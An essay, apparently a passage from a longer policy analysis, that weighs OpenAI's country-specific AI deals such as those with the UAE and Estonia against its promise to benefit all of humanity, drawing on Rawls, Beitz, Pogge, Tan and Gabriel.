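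OpenAI lists language, law and values together, but it needs a government less for the first two. It can improve its models' Estonian without asking a ministry, and it can read the published laws. When people disagree about values, however, someone has to choose, and the argument for country deals then depends on whether the government has the right to make that choice.

### May a government speak for its people?

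OpenAI's own answer depends on the government. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI leaves hard trade-offs, such as intrusions on privacy, to governments that are accountable to their publics and respect the rule of law. It doesn't want "regimes unaccountable to their populations" to settle how governments use AI. The principles cover only security and law enforcement, but it would be strange to let a government decide what students hear about politics if it is unfit to decide about surveillance.

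By that standard, the UAE's government has a weak claim to speak for its people. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the country 18 points out of 100, including 5 out of 40 for political rights. Seven hereditary rulers hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority. Political parties are illegal, and the limited elections are for an advisory body.

Many Emirati citizens probably support a ruler they didn't elect, though opinion is hard to measure where criticism can lead to prison. But only about one in seven inhabitants is a citizen, according to BTI, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's index of political change. Even if every citizen supported the government, it would speak for a small minority of the people who live there.

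This creates a conflict between the first two premises. If AI has to fit people's language and values, a chatbot adapted to Emirati dialect and customs does not suit a nurse from Manila or a bricklayer from Lahore. They would probably prefer the ordinary ChatGPT, which OpenAI reportedly plans to keep available in the UAE.

Migrants who move to the UAE for a job can reasonably be said to have accepted its traffic laws, and perhaps its rules on alcohol. It is less reasonable to say they accepted vaguer answers when they need information to protect themselves. For example, a worker whose employer withholds his wages needs to know what he can claim, where to complain and whether he could lose his visa for complaining.

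Elected governments have a much better claim to speak for their people, but they don't speak for everyone either. Estonia has a large Russian-speaking minority, and a ChatGPT adapted to the Estonian curriculum will suit some families better than others. Families it suits less well can at least complain to the school, the newspapers or a member of parliament, whereas a dissident in Abu Dhabi who objected publicly would risk prison.

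### Respect for peoples, or for the persons in them

The strongest philosophical support for leaving such choices to each country comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *The Law of Peoples* (Rawls, 1999), he asked how a liberal society should treat societies that organize themselves differently. He started from peoples, each with its own government and a shared idea of justice, rather than individuals. He avoided the word "states" because states in the traditional sense pursue power and wealth, while peoples are willing to treat one another as equals.

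A people can deserve equal treatment without being democratic. Rawls imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but other religions flourish and non-Muslims can become senior army officers. He called such a people "decent". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he thought that a liberal government shouldn't criticize decent peoples for not being liberal, or even offer them incentives to change, because he valued self-government and feared that pressure would cause resentment. On this view, a developer could sell Kazanistan's schools an AI tutor that treats Islam as the national religion.

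Rawls set strict conditions for this respect. A decent government must secure core human rights, which include physical security, property, equality before the law and some freedom of conscience, but not the right to vote. It must also consult all groups in society and reply honestly to dissent. Dissenters can reject the reply and protest again. If officials refuse to listen because they consider their critics incompetent, Rawls calls the regime paternalistic.

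The UAE imprisons critics, so it fails Rawls's condition on dissent. It might come closer to what he calls a benevolent absolutism, which honors human rights but gives people no meaningful role in politics, though the reports of enforced disappearances make even that doubtful. The advisory body doesn't prove that people have a meaningful role, because, as Rawls pointed out, rulers can consult people mainly to secure their loyalty or gauge the strength of the opposition. Rawls's example of Kazanistan also gives little guidance on migrants, because its minorities have lived there for generations, while most people in the UAE are foreigners and many came for work.

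Rawls's cosmopolitan critics think he should have started from individuals. Kok-Chor Tan explains their case in *Critical Notice* (Tan, 2001). Rawls had argued that, within a country, race and family background are matters of luck and shouldn't determine how well a person's life can go. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge say the same about nationality.

Rawls replied that societies should live with the results of their own policies. Beitz compares people who suffer under their government's bad policies to children who suffer from their parents' bad choices. Nobody would hold the children responsible, and many citizens had just as little say. In *Rawls on International Justice*, Pogge (2001) also asks why Rawls accommodates nonliberal societies abroad but not nonliberal people at home. Tan adds that liberals should tolerate other religions and philosophies but can't consistently tolerate political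 systems that deny people liberal rights.

OpenAI's promise sounds much closer to the critics' view, because it is made to humanity, and Altman and Pachocki want every person on Earth to have a personal AGI. Humanity includes migrants and prisoners, whether or not the government consults them. If OpenAI means this, it should judge the UAE deal by what it does for the people living there and treat the government's satisfaction only as evidence of that.

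The cosmopolitan view also has a serious problem, because someone still has to decide what the AI tells people. If governments don't, the decision probably falls to employees of a company in San Francisco, who weren't elected either. Rawls's worry about liberals imposing their ideals on others applies strongly here. Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of peoples*, acknowledges that Rawls's theory powerfully challenges cosmopolitan ones and considers how far the two might agree on policy.

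Rawls and a cosmopolitan would often agree about country deals. Both would accept lessons in Estonian and reject a chatbot that helps the police find peaceful critics. They might disagree if a Christian girl in Kazanistan asked her AI tutor whether it was fair that she could never become a senior judge. Rawls would probably let the tutor give only the country's reasons for the rule, provided she was free to object. A cosmopolitan would want the tutor to give her the case against it too.

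### Gabriel's search for values that people could share

Gabriel looks for a way to keep both governments and companies from imposing their values. He denies that whoever happens to govern a territory gains the right to determine how AI is used there. He also doubts that discovering the true morality would solve the problem, because many reasonable people would still reject it. The task in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* is therefore to find principles that people could accept for different reasons. It discusses three approaches:

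- Human rights have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the most widely accepted rights mainly rule out harming people, so they say little about what an AI should do for them. Rights to health care or education would give more guidance but have less support.
- Behind a "veil of ignorance", an idea from Rawls, people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and might want it to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. The choice is imaginary, though, and people might choose different principles for a personal assistant than for a welfare system.
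- Social choice combines people's actual views, for example through voting and discussion. Individuals' views are often inconsistent, and mathematical results show that every rule for combining people's rankings breaks some condition that seems reasonable.

Human rights are the easiest of these to use in a contract, and OpenAI already says they are paramount. The veil of ignorance is more useful as a quick test. An official would have to approve the rules for a national chatbot without knowing whether they would live under them as the crown prince, a Pakistani driver or an imprisoned blogger. They would probably keep the local dialect and drop any rule that let the chatbot omit facts without telling the user.

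Existing agreement on AI ethics is also less global than it looks. Gabriel cites a study of 84 sets of principles that found convergence on values such as transparency and fairness. Companies had written the largest share of these sets, and the study found little participation from Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America.

*A Matter of Principle*, a later paper by Gabriel and Keeling, puts more weight on how people arrive at the principles. It argues that developers have to justify an AI system's behavior to the people it affects, and that they should find principles for it through fair processes. By this standard, Estonia's discussions with students were a modest start. There is no sign of anything similar for the UAE.

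### One request from three governments

Every country teaches some version of its past, so a request about history is a good test of whether the limits on adaptation protect everyone. Suppose a government buys an AI tutor for its secondary schools. Forty years ago, its soldiers fired on striking dockworkers. The government says the strikers were armed and 12 people died. The victims' families and most independent historians think the strikers were unarmed and 60 died. The education ministry wants the tutor to teach the official account as settled and mention the other only if a student asks.

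If voters elected the government, the ministry has a good claim to decide whether students learn about the strike, at what age and for how long. But an election doesn't give the ministry special knowledge of how many people died. The developer should offer a compromise in which the tutor starts with the official account, labels it as official, and then gives the families' account and the evidence for each. If the ministry gets its original wish anyway, the country can still correct the mistake, because newspapers can report it, teachers can tell their classes, and the next government can change the instructions.

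If an autocracy made the same request, the tutor's answer would be no more false, but students would have fewer ways to find out. In the UAE, a 2025 law merged the media council, another government media body and the state news agency into a single authority, according to State Media Monitor (2026). The country ranks 158th out of 180 for press freedom. Where the government controls the newspapers and the textbooks, a foreign chatbot may be one of the few places to read what the families say, so slanting its answers does more damage. If the ministry can see the questions, a student could also get into trouble for asking.

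The compromise might also be illegal in an autocracy. In that case, the tutor should tell students that the law prevents it from discussing the strike. If the government forbids that notice too, the developer should sell a tutor that covers math and languages but not history. Students would lose little, because they would hear the official account in class anyway.

Now suppose the soldiers had fired across a border at fishermen from a neighboring country, and the official account also says the neighbor's coast rightfully belongs to the soldiers' own country. Even if the government were a model democracy with every citizen behind it, their agreement would not cover the neighbors, who can't vote there and have no part in the negotiations. Elections and newspapers also provide less protection here, because the opposition may be just as patriotic as the ministry. Students who grow up believing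 the coast is theirs may be more willing to fight for it.

The neighbor might buy a tutor from the same developer and ask for the opposite slant. Both governments would then be paying the developer to teach their children incompatible accounts of the same deaths. The developer should let each country choose the language and place names, but insist that both versions give the same facts, including who disputes them. An auditor could check this in an afternoon by asking both tutors the same 20 questions.

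OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts would rule out the request from all three governments, but it may not cover a ministry's tutor. If it doesn't, only the vaguer red-line principle on manipulation would apply. The neighbors have the least protection, because neither the developer nor the ministry has much reason to complain on their behalf.

### Who gets a deal

The eleven countries on OpenAI's January 2026 list have roughly 370 million people, less than 5% of the world's population. Ten are high-income, and Argentina is upper-middle-income. None is in Africa or South Asia. The program has grown since that list, so its share of the world's population is now higher.

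A partner country's wealth matters most for deals that include data centers, particularly if the country also has to invest in the United States. It matters much less for deals that cover training and software, as the examples of Chile and Jordan show, so a poor country could in principle already get one of those.

Nine of the eleven are also members of NATO or have the American status of major non-NATO ally. The exceptions are Ireland, which is neutral, and the UAE, which the United States calls a major defense partner. Eleven countries are too few to separate the effect of alliance from that of wealth, because most American allies are rich. But OpenAI says openly that alliance matters. When it released its open-weight models in August 2025, it described the program as helping "our allies and partners" and hoped that the models would encourage "swing states" to choose democratic AI over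 autocratic AI. A country that is neither an ally nor a swing state has less to offer in the contest between the two.

The third factor is administrative capacity, meaning whether a government has the people and institutions to carry out a deal. Estonia's school program, for example, relies on a foundation, education officials and university researchers. A health ministry with three computer specialists may be unable to spare any, even though it might gain the most from time-saving software. Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic suggests that a poor country can get a deal if its government is well organized.

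OpenAI aims to maintain its technology leadership and promote American-built AI, which makes its choice of partners harder to reconcile with its mission. In its national security principles, OpenAI wrote that its "duty is to all of humanity" and that its interests are therefore broader than any one government's.

One argument that country partnerships are compatible with the promise to benefit all of humanity is that human rights and the rule of law could suffer worldwide if authoritarian states had advanced AI and the United States and its allies didn't. This is a good reason to help Estonia defend itself against cyberattacks, which could also protect people in other countries. It is a weaker reason to build a giant AI campus for an absolute monarchy, and it doesn't explain why people in Malawi should wait for the benefits of AI.

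Suppose Malawi wanted an assistant in Chichewa for its rural nurses, and a US ally in the Gulf wanted another gigawatt of data center capacity. The assistant might do far more good per dollar, but the data center capacity would do more for OpenAI's lead in AI. OpenAI hasn't published a rule for ranking such requests. It could show that its duty to humanity comes first by signing several deals that bring it little revenue or strategic advantage.

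OpenAI presents the program as an alternative to Chinese AI, so it isn't meant for the 1.4 billion people in China, even though a promise to all of humanity includes them. Like people in the UAE, they didn't choose their government, so Beitz's comparison with children applies equally to them.

Deals can also directly affect countries outside them. In the same post on open-weight models, OpenAI wrote that the country with the most widely adopted models shapes the standards others follow, and called AI models "a form of soft power". In a June paper for European policymakers, OpenAI (2025) urged the United States and its allies to use other countries' interest in AI infrastructure to spread democratic AI. Some of those standards may be excellent, but countries without a deal would live under rules they had little part in writing.

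### Is partial access a step toward wider access?

OpenAI could reply that helping some countries is better than helping none. That is true of Estonia, because a student there who learns more algebra takes nothing away from a student in Malawi. No developer can start everywhere at once, and an early partner can find mistakes before they affect other countries.

For most people, the alternative to a country-specific version of ChatGPT is the ordinary one. A well-adapted tutor is probably better than that, but a chatbot that silently leaves out the political opposition's arguments may be worse. So even if partial access is better than none, that doesn't justify a deal that mainly replaces a better product.

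The more ambitious reply is that rich partners' money pays for computing that everyone uses. Some benefits do cross borders. Anyone can download OpenAI's open-weight models without a deal, although running the larger ones takes hardware that many clinics and schools don't have. Microsoft's work in Abu Dhabi on African languages is a small project by another company, but it shows that a laboratory in a rich partner country can help people in poor ones.

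Four kinds of evidence would show whether this happens on a larger scale:

- The share of the computing at Stargate UAE and similar sites that serves people outside the partner country, and how much of it goes to free users.
- What free users in poor countries can do with ChatGPT, measured every year. If the limits became looser faster after new data centers opened, the case would be stronger.
- The amount of revenue from rich partners that OpenAI spends on access elsewhere.
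- Results for people, such as whether nurses in a country without a deal make fewer mistakes when they use a free model.

OpenAI could publish the first three without revealing anything sensitive about individual users. The second would need careful interpretation, because AI gets cheaper every year for other reasons. If most of the new capacity went to the highest-paying customers while free users' limits stayed the same, the claim that country deals fund wider access would look weak.

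### Alternatives to relying on country deals

Beitz and Pogge's view suggests sharing the benefits through an international fund. In Tan's account, cosmopolitans want institutions to do as much as possible for the world's worst-off people. Developers and governments could pay a share of each large deal into a fund for people in countries without such deals. A 1% share of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE would be about $379 million, enough to buy 1.6 million people a year of ChatGPT Plus at full price.

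Rawls would object that this kind of redistribution has no end point and makes careful societies pay for careless ones, but the objection is weak for AI because a country's lack of advanced chips has a lot to do with its wealth and American export rules. A more serious objection is that nobody can make the United States or the developers contribute, and Washington currently uses access to AI to gain influence. A fund that paid governments could also fail to reach the people it was meant for, since equality between countries doesn't ensure equality within them.

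Rawls's alternative is a duty of assistance, which requires richer peoples to help a struggling society only until it can support just or decent institutions. For AI, this could mean training officials and setting up an independent data protection agency before selling the government anything. Tan objects that assistance treats the existing distribution of wealth as fair. On that view, the donor is giving away what it rightfully owns and can attach any conditions it likes, including that the country buy its models. If justice entitles poor countries to a share, the donor has to justify withholding any of it.

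Human-rights conditions would make a deal, or its renewal, depend on how the government treats people. Both sides of the philosophical debate could accept such conditions. Rawls thinks human rights limit what a regime may do within its own borders, and Tan cites the philosopher Brian Barry's view that others may withhold resources from a country that violates basic rights, even if it is owed them. The main objection is that withholding AI also hurts residents who did nothing wrong, while the government can download a Chinese model. A developer could reduce that harm by exempting schools and clinics and applying the conditions to police work, official chatbots and new data centers.

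A fair process of the kind Gabriel and Keeling favor would give people affected by a model a say in how the developer adapts it. A panel for the UAE might include citizens, migrant workers and members of religious minorities, and the developer would publish the panel's conclusions, including any it rejected. The main objection is that people can't speak freely in the countries where such a panel matters most. Recruiting people who have worked in the Gulf and since gone home would partly solve this. They know what a worker there might need to ask a chatbot, and they have less to fear from speaking honestly.
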